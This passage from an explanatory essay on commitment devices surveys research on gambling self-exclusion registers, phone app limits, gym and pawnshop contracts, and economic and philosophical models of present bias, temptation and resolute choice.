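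The survey's best evidence that the lock itself has an effect comes from attempts to leave. Fourteen per cent of respondents had tried to cancel early, and only 2% had succeeded. The few interviewees who had tried gave up when they were required to see a counsellor or doctor, and all of them were glad to still be on the register. Another registrant said, "If it was easy to come off the Register, I would have done it". The obstacle seems to have kept these people on the register when their own resolve would not have.

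Eccles gives the same 2% cancellation rate for all registrants, which the operator thought was high. The operator found that people with longer exclusions were more likely to cancel, but in the survey, cancellation was most common among people with exclusions of less than a year. Only 41 survey respondents had cancelled or tried to, so the operator's records are the better guide. People on a three-month exclusion also can't cancel it early unless they have registered before.

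By late 2025, over 5,800 people had registered for another exclusion after completing one, and over 4,000 had extended theirs before it ended.

### Ways round the block

An excluded gambler can bet in someone else's name, ask a friend to place the bet, or open an account with details that don't match those on the register. According to a news report that Eccles cites, one man lost more than 70,000 Australian dollars after using a different first name, email address and phone number.

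Betting companies told Eccles that some customers use self-exclusion to get a free bet. They register for exclusion with details that won't match their betting account, then place a bet. If the bet wins, they keep the winnings, and if it loses, they claim their money back because they were excluded. A commitment device that penalizes only the company can make gambling more attractive to people willing to exploit it.

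Nobody knows how common evasion is. ACMA receives 20 to 30 complaints a month about deliberate evasion, and officials and companies believe it is uncommon. But complaints are a poor measure, because people evading their own exclusion have little reason to report it, and most survey respondents did not know they could complain when a company broke the rules.

Others move to gambling that the register doesn't cover. In ACMA's survey, 16% said they had increased their betting in person, and 4% said they had started betting in person. An independent review described in Focus Gaming News' *8% of self-excluded players use unlicensed gambling platforms, Gamstop says* found that about 8% of people on Gamstop have gambled on unlicensed sites. If the share is still the same, that is nearly 50,000 people.

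The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, names self-excluders as one of four groups that use illegal gambling sites. The other three mostly use these sites in addition to licensed ones. Self-excluders use them instead of licensed sites, which must check the self-exclusion register and turn them away.

People can close some of these gaps by combining a register with software that blocks gambling sites on their own devices. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a British programme that combines both with advice from counsellors. 68% of users said that using more than one of the three made it much easier to gamble less. This figure is also self-reported, and according to the report, offshore and cryptocurrency gambling remain a problem.

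### Limits people set on their own phones

Phone limits are easier to study, because researchers can measure use directly and give the limits to only some people. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song did this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. Some, chosen at random, could also use it to set a daily limit for each of their other apps, and any change to a limit took effect the next day.

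Over 12 weeks, participants who could set limits on their phone apps spent 22 minutes a day (about 16%) less on social media, web browsers and YouTube than those who could not. Nobody paid them to cut back. On average, participants were willing to give up about 4 dollars to have the limits for three weeks.

Four dollars is a small price for avoiding nearly eight hours of unwanted screen time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song think people undervalue limits because they are only partly aware of their self-control problems and so underestimate how often they will need the limits. The researchers also estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on their economic model as well as the experiment, so it is less certain than the 22-minute figure.

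### How strict should a block be?

The limits that come with a phone are often much weaker. Apple's Screen Time shows a warning when the time is up, but the user can tap "Ignore Limit" and carry on. The program Freedom, by contrast, blocks websites with no way to override it. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) write in *SwitchTube* that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more but also frustrate people, who may then stop using them. When researchers tested restrictions of varying difficulty in a tool called HabitLab, users tended to start with the hard ones and drift towards the easy ones, while still hoping to return to the hard ones.

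A strict block also removes things that people want. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, and about half were trying to change how they used it or planned to within a month. Only about a third of the goals they gave were to watch less, while about half were to watch different videos, such as more educational ones. For many of these people, a daily limit on the whole app would also block the videos they want to watch.

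Lukoff and colleagues built a version of YouTube that let people switch between a page of recommendations and a plain search box. In a three-week trial, 46 people spent one week with the switching version and one week with each page alone. They were generally more satisfied when they could switch, and felt their viewing fitted their goals better. The trial was too short and small to show whether people would still choose the search box after a few months.

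A delay is another way to combine strictness with flexibility. Most British banks will block card payments to gambling companies on request. The customer can usually turn the block off in the bank's app, but many banks then wait 48 or 72 hours before letting payments through.

The β-δ formula explains why this can work. Suppose a bet is worth 6 units of excitement tonight and costs 8 units of regret tomorrow, and the gambler's β is 1/2. If he can bet immediately, the bet is worth

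$$6 - \tfrac{1}{2}(8) = 2$$

and he places it. If he has to ask for the block to come off and wait two days, both the excitement and the regret lie in the future, so the same bet is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 8) = -1$$

and he doesn't ask. The "Ignore Limit" button fails because pressing it costs almost nothing, and only a cost above 2 would stop him. The delay needs no penalty and does not trap someone who has a good reason to remove the block, since they can wait two days.

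The delay protects him less well if he is naive, because he may expect to bet sensibly from then on and turn the block off while he feels no temptation. Two days later he can bet as soon as the urge returns. A delay also fails if the urge outlasts it, which is an argument for BetStop's seven days and the conversation with a counsellor or doctor.

Whoever runs a block has to decide whether a request to lift it is a lapse or a real change of mind. Psychiatrists face the same question with self-binding directives, in which patients ask in advance for treatment they expect to refuse when they are ill. Some campaigners told Eccles that leaving BetStop is too easy. Registrants can now complete the declaration online, and the campaigners want stronger proof that registrants have seen a professional. Eccles recommends considering this, but warns that making it too hard to leave could stop people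 from joining.

For the same reason, he rejects a suggestion, mainly from the betting industry, to offer only lifetime exclusions. Deposits did worse than rewards in this way in the American smoking trial.

BetStop partly avoids the problem by making the block easy to start or extend and hard to end early. Someone who has just lost money can register in five minutes and extend the exclusion online at any time, but leaving early requires seeing a professional, making a declaration and waiting a week. The protection stops when the chosen term ends, and companies may then advertise to the person again. According to ACMA, one company emailed gambling promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended.

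## Does choosing a restriction show that people want it?

People sign up for BetStop on their own initiative, but in most of the trials a researcher or bank employee offered people a contract and they accepted. Economists have often taken acceptance as proof that people foresee their own present bias, since a time-consistent person has no use for a contract that can only cost them money.

People may accept a commitment device for reasons other than wanting the restriction. They may misjudge the terms, feel so sure of keeping their promise that the penalty seems irrelevant, or want to please whoever is making the offer. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies of how many people accept these devices, and only 17 of them mention explanations like these.

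### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering people opposite contracts. Online, 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern American city answered questions about the contracts, and the gym then recorded their visits for four weeks. One question offered 80 dollars outright or 80 dollars only for going at least 12 times. The second option could never pay more than the first, so it was a pure commitment. Another question offered 80 dollars outright or 80 dollars only for going 11 times or fewer. Most participants answered similar pairs of questions about 8 and 16 visits.

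| Number of visits | Took the contract to go at least this often | Took the contract to go less often than this | Share of those taking the first contract who also took the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A person might want help to go more often or to go less often, but signing both contracts can't solve a self-control problem. Yet nearly half of those who signed up to go more often also signed up to go less often, and people who signed either contract were more likely to sign the other.

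Carrera and colleagues think that many people simply value unfamiliar contracts with some error, and a yes-or-no question turns such errors into apparent demand. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract and that everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. The share who accept is then

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14,$$

nearly three times the share who want it. People who judge such offers badly will also tend to accept both kinds, which explains the overlap. Some people may just like saying yes, or assume that researchers would offer them only something worthwhile.

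Careless reading doesn't seem to explain why some people chose both the "more" and "fewer" contracts. Participants who expected to go often thought they were likely to meet the "more" contract and unlikely to meet the "fewer" one. Leaving out everyone who failed an attention or comprehension check, or who chose an obviously worse payment, lowered demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. People also weren't just collecting money for what they would have done anyway, because those who expected to exceed the "fewer" contract's limit by two or four visits were nearly as likely to accept it.

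The stakes were lower than they look, though, because a random draw decided which answer would take effect. In the first two of the three waves, the contract questions together had less than a 1% chance of being drawn. The instructions told participants that smaller payments were likelier to be drawn. People probably think harder about a contract that is certain to bind them, so choices may be less noisy in trials with such contracts.

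### A measure that does not rely on contracts

Carrera and colleagues also wanted to know whether the contracts at least went to people who foresaw their own lapses. To measure present bias separately, they asked participants how often they would go to the gym if they earned 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 12 dollars a visit, and what fixed payment they would value as much as each scheme.

A time-consistent woman who expects to go 12 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about 12 dollars. The extra dollar may bring her in once more, but she would be nearly indifferent about that visit, so it adds almost nothing. A woman who expects to skip sessions that she would now like to attend has a reason to pay more, because the money will get her to go. Carrera and colleagues call the excess the behaviour change premium. If w(p) is what a scheme paying p dollars a visit is worth to her, and a(p) is the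 number of visits she expects to make under it, then raising the rate by Δ gives a premium of

$$\frac{w(p+\Delta) - w(p)}{\Delta} - \frac{a(p+\Delta) + a(p)}{2}$$

per dollar. Some people will overstate what a scheme is worth and others will understate it, but these errors cancel out in the average, as they can't when the answer is yes or no.

Participants expected to make 11.5 visits on average without payment and 12.9 if paid a dollar a visit. That first dollar a visit would have been worth about 12.20 dollars to time-consistent people, but participants valued it at 18.30. Carrera and colleagues mostly set this result aside, since people may have liked the idea of any incentive at all. For further increases in the payment, the premium over the time-consistent value averaged 1.20 dollars, or 1.78 dollars for each extra visit participants expected to make.

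So people foresaw some of their present bias but underestimated it. They expected to make 11.5 visits without payment, but those who received no payment made 7.2. Using the β-δ formula, Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55 and an average believed β of 0.84, so the typical participant was partly naive.

Accepting a contract was a poor guide to a person's premium. Someone whose premium was one standard deviation higher was only 2.7 percentage points more likely to accept a contract to exercise more. People who overestimated their attendance more were also more likely to accept one. Counting only people who accepted a contract to exercise more and refused one to exercise less did not strengthen the link with the premium. Measurement error in the premium would weaken any correlation, but the measure was not all noise, because the premium was clearly higher among people whose goals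 exceeded their forecasts.

The best evidence comes from an added experiment in which Carrera and colleagues showed a random half of the participants a graph of their own visits over the previous 20 weeks before asking the questions. This had no effect in the first wave. In later waves, they also asked people to estimate their average from the graph and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This version lowered people's forecasts and raised the premium by $1.36, from $0.66 among those who saw nothing. Demand for contracts fell by 8 percentage points, from 52%, when it should have risen if contracts appealed to people who knew their own weakness.

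The fall makes sense if people had been accepting the contract out of overconfidence. Someone who expects to go 13 times thinks the 12-visit contract costs nothing. Once she realises she will probably go about seven times, she sees that she could lose 80 dollars. This agrees with John's finding that savers who admitted less temptation were more likely to sign up and default, and with a model by Laibson in which few people should want a penalty when they are unsure what will come up.

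### A contract or a subsidy

In the third wave, Carrera and colleagues randomly assigned some people a gym contract that paid 80 dollars only if they went at least 12 times. By the usual standards it was a success, raising attendance by about 3.5 visits among those who had wanted the contract and by 4.0 among those who had turned it down. But 35% of those who wanted it missed the target and got nothing.

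To judge whether the contract was worthwhile, Carrera and colleagues used their fitted model to compare it with a subsidy of 1.90 dollars a visit for everyone, which would produce the same number of extra visits. They valued the health benefits at an average of about 10 dollars a visit, as participants implicitly did, and weighed costs and benefits as someone planning in advance would, without the extra discount on the future. The figures are averages over everyone, including those who refused the contract.

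| Per person over four weeks | Offering the 12-visit contract | Subsidy of 1.90 dollars a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Health benefits (dollars) | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Cost in time and effort (dollars) | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Net gain before any payments (dollars) | 1.2 | 4.4 |

The people who accepted the contract ended up 18.69 dollars worse off on average, because the money they lost far outweighed the value of the extra exercise. Even if someone else benefits from that money, the contract achieves much less than the subsidy. It affects only the people who accept it, and they were not the ones with the most to gain. It also lets them put off exercising until the last days of the month, when they have to go even if it is inconvenient. The subsidy gives everyone the same small incentive every day.

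But someone has to pay for the subsidy, at an implied cost of about 19 dollars a person over the four weeks. Carrera and colleagues count this cost as a transfer, not a loss.

Despite the average loss, some people may well have wanted the help and got it, since just over half of those who signed up to exercise more did not also sign up to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues also tested only one kind of contract, in which a person who went to the gym 11 times lost as much as one who never went. By contrast, the daily targets in Mysore rarely cost the workers money.

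### When someone else can see the choice

People may also accept a restriction to make a good impression. In *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, Exley and Naecker (2017) worked with a public service centre at Stanford University that had a problem with students signing up for its free workshops and not coming. They promised each student a 15-dollar gift card for attending. The student chose how much of it to give up if they did not attend, from nothing to the full amount.

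Exley and Naecker told one group of students that their choice would stay private, and another that the programme director, who knew most of the students personally, would see it. The director saw who attended in both groups, so the groups differed only in whether the director learned what a student had staked.

Of the 29 students who chose in private, 41% put some money at stake, and the average stake was $5.17. Of the 31 who chose in public, 65% did, and the average stake was $8.87. The difference in average stake is just significant at the 5% level, but the difference in the percentage of students who staked money is not. With only 60 students, the true effect of an audience could be much smaller or larger.

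The stakes did not noticeably improve attendance, which was 55% among students with no contract, 52% among those who chose in private and 58% among those who chose in public. The few who explained their absence in a follow-up survey blamed illness, forgetting or unexpected work. Exley and Naecker suggest that a busy student might stake the money to show the director they valued the workshop, even though they knew they might miss it.

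In many commitment trials, people choose in front of someone else, as they did when marketers offered SEED in people's homes. Take-up rates measured face to face may therefore overstate how many people want to restrain themselves. An audience can't fully explain take-up, though, since two in five of the Stanford students staked money in private.

### Borrowers who turn down a helpful restriction

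If people sometimes accept restrictions that do them no good, they may also refuse ones that would help. An ordinary trial can't show this because it doesn't measure how the restriction would have affected those who refused it. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, solved this problem by imposing a payment schedule on some people and letting others choose.

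They studied about 4,500 clients of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. A client typically hands over gold and borrows 70% of its value for three months, at 7% interest a month. There are no set instalments, and the client can repay at any time. Clients who have not repaid by the end lose the gold and anything they have already paid. This happens with 44% of the loans, although borrowers in the study put their chance of getting their property back at 92% on average.

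DiTraglia and colleagues gave one group of borrowers the usual contract. A second group had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a late fee of 2% of the instalment. A third group could choose between the two contracts. The instalment contract offered no discount, so a borrower who needed no help with saving had nothing to gain from it.

Only 11% of the third group chose instalments. Yet in the group that had no choice, instalments cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points and the average cost of borrowing by 19%.

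Comparing the second group with the third shows how instalments affected people who would have refused them. Everyone in the second group paid in instalments, while in the third only the 11% who chose them did. If choosing a contract has no effect of its own, any difference between the groups must come from the other 89%. Instalments saved these people an average of 192 pesos, or 6.8% of the loan. DiTraglia and colleagues found no evidence that people who chose instalments gained more than those who refused them. That comparison is imprecise because so few people chose instalments, but the 192-peso estimate does not depend on it.

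Those who refused may have had good reasons, such as wanting to keep the cash for longer, but DiTraglia and colleagues calculate that the usual contract would be worth its extra cost only at a discount rate of over 1000%. Allowing for trips to the shop and the sentimental value of the jewellery does not change this result. They think the most likely explanation is overconfidence, because borrowers who are sure of getting their gold back see no need for help. But their survey measures of overconfidence and present bias did not predict who chose instalments, so this remains a guess. The schedule may also have worked partly as a reminder, in which case people needed the structure more than the penalty.

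Overconfidence seems to have led people to accept a restriction at the gym and refuse one at the pawnshop. Someone sure of how she will behave sees little difference between having the restriction and not having it, so small things can decide her choice. Accepting the restriction meant ticking a box at the gym, but at the pawnshop it meant giving up the familiar contract and coming in every month.

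### How much people will pay

Paying for a restriction is better evidence of wanting it than accepting one for free. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues list, an average of 47% of people accepted a possible penalty when the researchers supplied the money at stake, but only 22% did when it was their own. The studies differ in many other ways, but people seem to be more careful with their own money.

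Few researchers have charged people for a restriction or measured what they would pay for one. In the studies that did, the amounts range from almost nothing to a good part of a person's income.

| Restriction | Price | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on one's own later work in a laboratory task | 25 cents | 9% accepted, compared with 59% when it was free |
| Savings account with a 10% withdrawal penalty | One percentage point of interest | 28% of the money |
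| Daily limits on phone apps for three weeks | About 4 dollars | The average amount people would give up |
| Pay that depends on sobriety, in Chennai | At least 30 rupees a visit, about a tenth of a day's earnings | About a third of the men |
| Less frequent pay for Kenyan dairy farmers | 15% of the milk price | Most of the farmers |

Someone who put 28 of 100 dollars into the restricted savings account gave up only 28 cents a year, because the account paid one percentage point less interest. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes the rickshaw drivers in Chennai as the notable exception to the rule that people rarely pay for commitment. Drinking cost these men far more than a phone app costs most of its users, so they may have had better reason to pay.

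Error is an unlikely explanation for the men's choices, which were expensive and, by Schilbach's count, consistent. It also doesn't explain the results in Mysore, where workers who benefited from targets learned to choose them more often than other workers did. The gym members, by contrast, chose only once, before they had tried the contract.

### Restrictions that come with a job or a degree

Laibson points out that people live under many restrictions they never asked for. Universities impose attendance rules, intermediate deadlines and surprise tests, and some block the internet in classrooms. Employers impose fixed hours, progress reports and regular reviews. Neither advertises these restrictions as attractions. Hardly anyone sells pure commitment devices, and he can name little besides website blockers and alarm clocks that jump off the bedside table. Self-exclusion from gambling is a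 large exception, but it depends on regulators to make companies comply.

He calls this combination the commitment puzzle. If people were sophisticated, we would expect employers to boast about their deadlines. If people were naive, we would expect employers to do better by exploiting them, for example by promising high pay for an amount of work that people expect to do but won't.

His answer is that people often choose an employer or a university by its reputation, without trying to predict how they will behave there. Suppose that effort e costs a worker e²/2 on the day and earns her e the day after. Her total gain, without any extra markdown on the future, is

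$$e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2,$$

which is highest at 1/2, when e is 1. With a β of 1/2, she will put in an effort of only 1/2 if left to herself, and gain 3/8. A naive worker expects to put in the full effort anyway, so a strict employer who holds her to it seems to offer nothing extra. But if she asks people who already work there, those with the strict employer will report a gain of 1/2 and those with the lenient one 3/8. She picks the strict employer because its workers do better, without ever wanting the strictness.

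This works only if she can learn something new about herself from other people's experience. An online experiment by Annastasia Fedyk, which Laibson describes, suggests that she can. Participants had an average β of 0.82. Their estimate of other people's β was close, at 0.87, but they put their own at 1.03, which would mean they had no present bias.

Deadlines and reviews also help employers to coordinate work, so their existence is only weak evidence that they serve the workers. An institution also has little reason to offer helpful restrictions unless it earns more from a good reputation than from its customers' mistakes. In Mexico City, pawnshop borrowers who had to pay in instalments were 6 percentage points more likely to borrow from the same lender again. DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that requiring instalments would still reduce the lender's earnings by 12% to 19% per borrower,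 because it makes more when a client loses the pawned gold than when the client repays. No pawnshop in the city offered instalments outside the experiment.

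## When is it rational for one person alone to want fewer options?

Gym members signed contracts that lost them money, and pawnshop borrowers refused a payment schedule that would have saved them money. People's choices are therefore a poor guide to whether a restriction is worth having. Another approach is to calculate what a restriction would do for someone who knows her own present bias exactly.

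For the woman with a β of 1/2, an exercise session takes effort worth 6 on the day and brings benefits worth 8 the day after. She values the session at 1 the day before but skips it when the day comes, so a device that forced her to go would be worth 1 to her, assuming that nothing can go wrong.

### Bad days

Suppose that with probability p she wakes up with a sore knee, and the session costs 12 instead of 6. Seen from the day before, a session on a bad day is worth ½(8 − 12) = −2. A hard commitment sends her to the gym either way, so it is worth

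$$(1-p)(1) + p(-2) = 1 - 3p.$$

Without the device she skips on both kinds of day and gets 0, so it is worth having only if p is below 1/3. If one day in ten is bad, she would pay up to 0.7 for it, but if four days in ten are bad, she should refuse it even for free.

An exemption for bad days raises the value of the lock to 1 − p, which is positive unless her knee hurts every day. But someone has to check that her knee really hurts. On an ordinary day, going feels like −2, so if she only had to claim to be in pain, she would do so every time and the device would be worth nothing. SEED's bank asked for documents for the same reason.

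When nobody can check, a fine can do part of the job. On an ordinary day she will go if skipping costs her more than 2 on the spot. On a bad day going feels like −12 + 4 = −8, so she will stay at home and pay any fine smaller than 8. With a fine just over 2, the arrangement is worth about

$$(1-p)(1) - p\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\right) = 1 - 2p.$$

| Chance of a bad day | Lock | Fine of just over 2 | Exemption with proof |
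|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The fine is better than the lock because paying 2 on a bad day is less unpleasant than exercising. This no longer holds if the fine is above 4. The fine must also be large enough to work on ordinary days, and most of John's savers chose penalties that were too small. A lock can't be set too low, so someone unsure of her own β might prefer it even though it is worse in theory.

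### How much freedom to leave

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask the more general question of which options a person should leave herself. Their person divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and spending later, k. She does not know in advance how urgent her present needs will be, and θ (theta) measures that urgency. When she plans, she values a division at

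$$\theta U(c) + W(k),$$

where U and W are the satisfaction she gets from spending now and later. When the moment comes, she values it at

$$\theta U(c) + \beta W(k).$$

If an outsider could verify θ, her level of need, she could sign a contract fixing her spending for each level and lose nothing by committing. But if only she can observe θ, any option she leaves open for emergencies is also open to her when she is merely tempted.

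Dividing the second formula by β shows that, at the moment of choice, she behaves as her planning self would if the urgency were θ/β. Suppose that θ is 1 on an ordinary day and 1.5 in an emergency. With a β of 1/2, an ordinary day feels like an urgency of 2, which is more than the urgency of a real emergency. An option for emergencies would tempt her every day, so she does best to fix her spending in advance. With a β of 0.8, an ordinary day feels like 1.25, so she can have an emergency option that she will leave alone on ordinary days. Amador and colleagues show that the dividing line for β is the ratio of the two urgencies, here 2/3.

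Real needs come in more than two sizes, so suppose that θ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8. Whenever θ is above 1.2, she wants to spend more than she would have planned for even the greatest possible need, a θ of 1.5. A cap on spending at that planned amount therefore removes only choices that no need could justify, and a somewhat tighter cap may be even better.

A cap on spending now is the same as a minimum on saving. Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum, and they give the conditions under which a minimum alone is best, leaving the person free to save more. They point out that most pension systems in effect impose such a minimum. Their reasoning also applies to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, where the equivalent is a spending cap.

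They also claimed that with two levels of need the best arrangement never involves wasting money. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, show that this is wrong. The best arrangement can make a person waste money, and the waste can fall on those whose needs are most urgent. The fine in the exercise example is this kind of waste. The woman pays it only on her bad days, when she is right to stay at home, because the threat of paying it gets her to the gym on the other days.

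### When procrastination is cheaper than the cure

Even a sophisticated person may find that no available device is worth the trouble. Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, tried to put realistic numbers on this for a one-off chore, such as signing up for a retirement plan to which an employer contributes. The chore takes about an hour. The time and effort are worth between 0 and 40 dollars to the person, depending on the day, and she learns the amount each morning. Every day of delay costs her 5 dollars in lost contributions. She has a β of 0.7 and knows it. The evening before the first day, she can bind herself to do the chore the next day, however high that amount turns out to be.

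Solving the model with these numbers gives the following.

| | Does the chore when it costs less than | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent person | $20.00 | $15 |
| Present-biased person, no device | $14.70 | about $16 |
| Present-biased person, bound to the first day | any amount | $20 |

The present-biased person waits too long for an easy day, but this costs her only about a dollar. Binding herself would cost her 4 dollars more than procrastinating, because she might have to do the chore on a day when it costs 40. Binding herself is worthwhile only if each day of delay costs between about 11 and 37 dollars. Above that range, she would do the chore on the first day without being forced.

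Partial naivety narrows the range. If her β is 0.7 but she believes it is 0.85, she sees a reason to bind herself only when a day's delay costs between about 15 and 27 dollars. Setting up a contract also takes time and may cost money, and Laibson finds that demand almost disappears at a price of 5 dollars. Even a fully sophisticated person would buy the contract only if the cost of the chore hardly varied from day to day, or varied by an implausible amount, with a standard deviation above 92 dollars around an average of 20. He concludes that demand for commitment is "a special case rather than the general case".

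This fits the laboratory task in which most people accepted a free restriction but few would pay 25 cents for it. But the result depends on the chore. The person Laibson describes loses only a few dollars by procrastinating and is offered only one device, the strictest possible. A rickshaw driver who expects to drink away much of each day's earnings has far more to gain, and he would lose less under a payment scheme that he can fail on a bad day than under a lock. Laibson leaves open how many realistic situations would lead people to value a workable contract highly.

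### Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist

In all these calculations, the person wants a restriction only because she expects to give in without it. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who may want a restriction even though she expects to resist temptation. The example is a woman choosing where to have lunch. In the morning she would rather have a vegetarian meal than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime.

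Each dish has two values. Its value to her as she judges it in the morning is u, and the strength of its pull at lunchtime is v. A menu A is worth

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A}\, v(y).$$

At lunch she picks the dish with the highest total of u and v. The last term is the pull of the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she eats it. If she eats something else, the cost of her self-control is the difference between the pull of the most tempting dish and the pull of the one she eats.

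Let a salad have a u of 5 and a v of 0, and a burger a u of 1 and a v of 3. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 5 to her, and one that serves only burgers is worth 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. A restaurant that serves both is worth

$$\max(5+0,\ 1+3) - \max(0,\ 3) = 5 - 3 = 2.$$

She eats the salad at both restaurants that offer it. But when the burger is on the menu, she has to resist it, which makes the meal worth 3 less to her, so she would give up as much as 3 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve burgers. If the burger's pull were 5, she would eat it, and the menu with both would be worth 6 − 5 = 1, the same as a menu with only the burger.

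Gul and Pesendorfer keep her preferences stable and drop only the condition that she can pass over an option without effort. In Strotz's approach, the woman at lunch is in effect a different person from the woman in the morning, so taking away the burger always makes one of them worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer model a single woman, who is better off when the burger is unavailable. They get this clear answer partly by counting the craving only as a harm. If she gives in and eats the burger, she gets its morning value of 1 and nothing for satisfying the craving.

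Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from a handful of assumptions about how people rank menus. The distinctive one, Set Betweenness, is that combining two menus produces one that is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer had themselves mentioned that temptations might add up. For example, someone who could manage a menu of salad and chips, or one of salad and cake, might find a menu of all three worse than either.

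Set Betweenness also rules out option value, because it implies that combining two menus never produces one worth more than the better of the two. Amador and colleagues extend their analysis to Gul and Pesendorfer's kind of temptation by adding uncertain needs. Spending limits then help both by raising saving and by making it less of a struggle.

#### A test with a story

A researcher who sees somebody eat a salad in a vegetarian restaurant can't tell whether that person would have resisted a burger. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) therefore sometimes gave people a temptation they had asked to have removed, to see whether they would resist it.

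She had 120 people at New York University write down something incredible or strange that had happened to them, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. Participants then had to spend up to an hour watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, without warning, they had to enter the last number shown, and they earned 2 dollars for each correct answer. Anyone who read the chosen story during the task lost one of the five payments.

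Before the task, people ranked three arrangements: working without access to the story, getting the story for certain, and deciding during the task. Toussaert then used a random draw to assign the arrangements. Half the time, people got to decide during the task regardless of their ranking, and otherwise their ranking affected the odds. She also measured how much money they would give up, or how much extra work they would do, to move to an arrangement they had ranked higher.

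The most common ranking, given by 43 people (36%), put no access first, the choice second and the story last. This is the order in Gul and Pesendorfer's model when the person expects to resist. Some of the 43 may have been indifferent, because the ranking alone did not strictly reward people for admitting it. Taking account of what people would pay, 28 remain (23%). People ranking at random would have given the most common order about 8% of the time. Only three people put no access first and ranked the choice and the story equally below it, as a present-biased person who is sure of giving in should.

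Only one of the 43 expected that someone with the same ranking would read the story. Twenty-seven of them ended up with the choice they had wanted to avoid, and one of those 27 read it. Those who said they were interested in the story would pay more to be rid of it, about 20 cents compared with 7 cents for the others. The chance people gave themselves of reading the story did not explain how much they would pay, as it should have if they had been insuring themselves against a lapse.

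People who could have read the story also did worse at the task. About 32% of them got all five numbers right, compared with 52% of those without access. The difference suggests that resisting the story took up attention, though it is only marginally significant once Toussaert allows for keener people being more likely to get the arrangement without the story.

The experiment provides good evidence that some people restrict themselves to avoid the effort of resisting temptation. It provides much less evidence about how many do so because they fear giving in. The temptation was mild, the session was short, and only 16 of the 87 people with the choice read the story, so few had reason to fear a lapse. People have more reason to fear one with smoking and drinking. Even so, Toussaert points out that a ban on smoking in public places may help former smokers who would not have relapsed, because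 they no longer have to resist the urge to smoke. If so, studies that count only changes in behaviour underestimate the benefits of restrictions.

### Keeping a plan without the ropes

Every device described so far takes money or effort, or reduces flexibility. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that rational people could often do without them. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, writing about rules that people live under together, he describes precommitment as a second-best method that only partly works and uses up scarce resources. The alternative is resolute choice, in which a person makes a plan and carries it out because she made it, even if she would now prefer to do something else.

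A resolute woman plans to exercise unless she has a bad day. The plan is worth 1 − p to her, the same as a lock with a verified exemption, and she doesn't have to prove to anyone that her day is bad. But on an ordinary morning, going is worth −2 by her own weights at that moment, so it is unclear why going would be rational.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and David Gauthier answer that being rational means reasoning in the way that best serves one's concerns overall, rather than picking the best action each time. Someone who reconsiders every morning gets 0, while someone who sticks to her plans gets 1 − p.

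Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests McClennen and Gauthier's theory. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. He pays in the morning, and you keep the money even if you don't drink. Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But once you have the money, you have no reason to drink, and if you know this at midnight, you can hardly intend to. McClennen and Gauthier hold that a person who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. Many philosophers find that impossible to believe and count it against the theory.

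Michael Bratman's less demanding version is that a planner should consider how she will see things when the plan is complete, and should normally avoid changing it in ways she will regret. If the woman skips the gym, she will wish the next day that she had gone, so she should keep to her plan. This test does not support drinking the toxin, since someone who pours it away has the money, avoids the illness, and has nothing to regret.

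Resoluteness can also help people whose preferences never change. Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through him, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and be paid 10,000 dollars, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money and move up. At the top he is in excruciating pain and would give up all the money to return to 0. He has no present bias, but he would be better off if somebody locked the dial at a low setting, or if he chose a stopping point and kept to it.

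Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think he needs neither. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web won't miss the deadline by surfing for one more second, but she will if she goes on long enough. She only has to stop in time, whether or not she stops at a moment she planned. On this view, a device that punishes every lapse is stricter than the goal requires.

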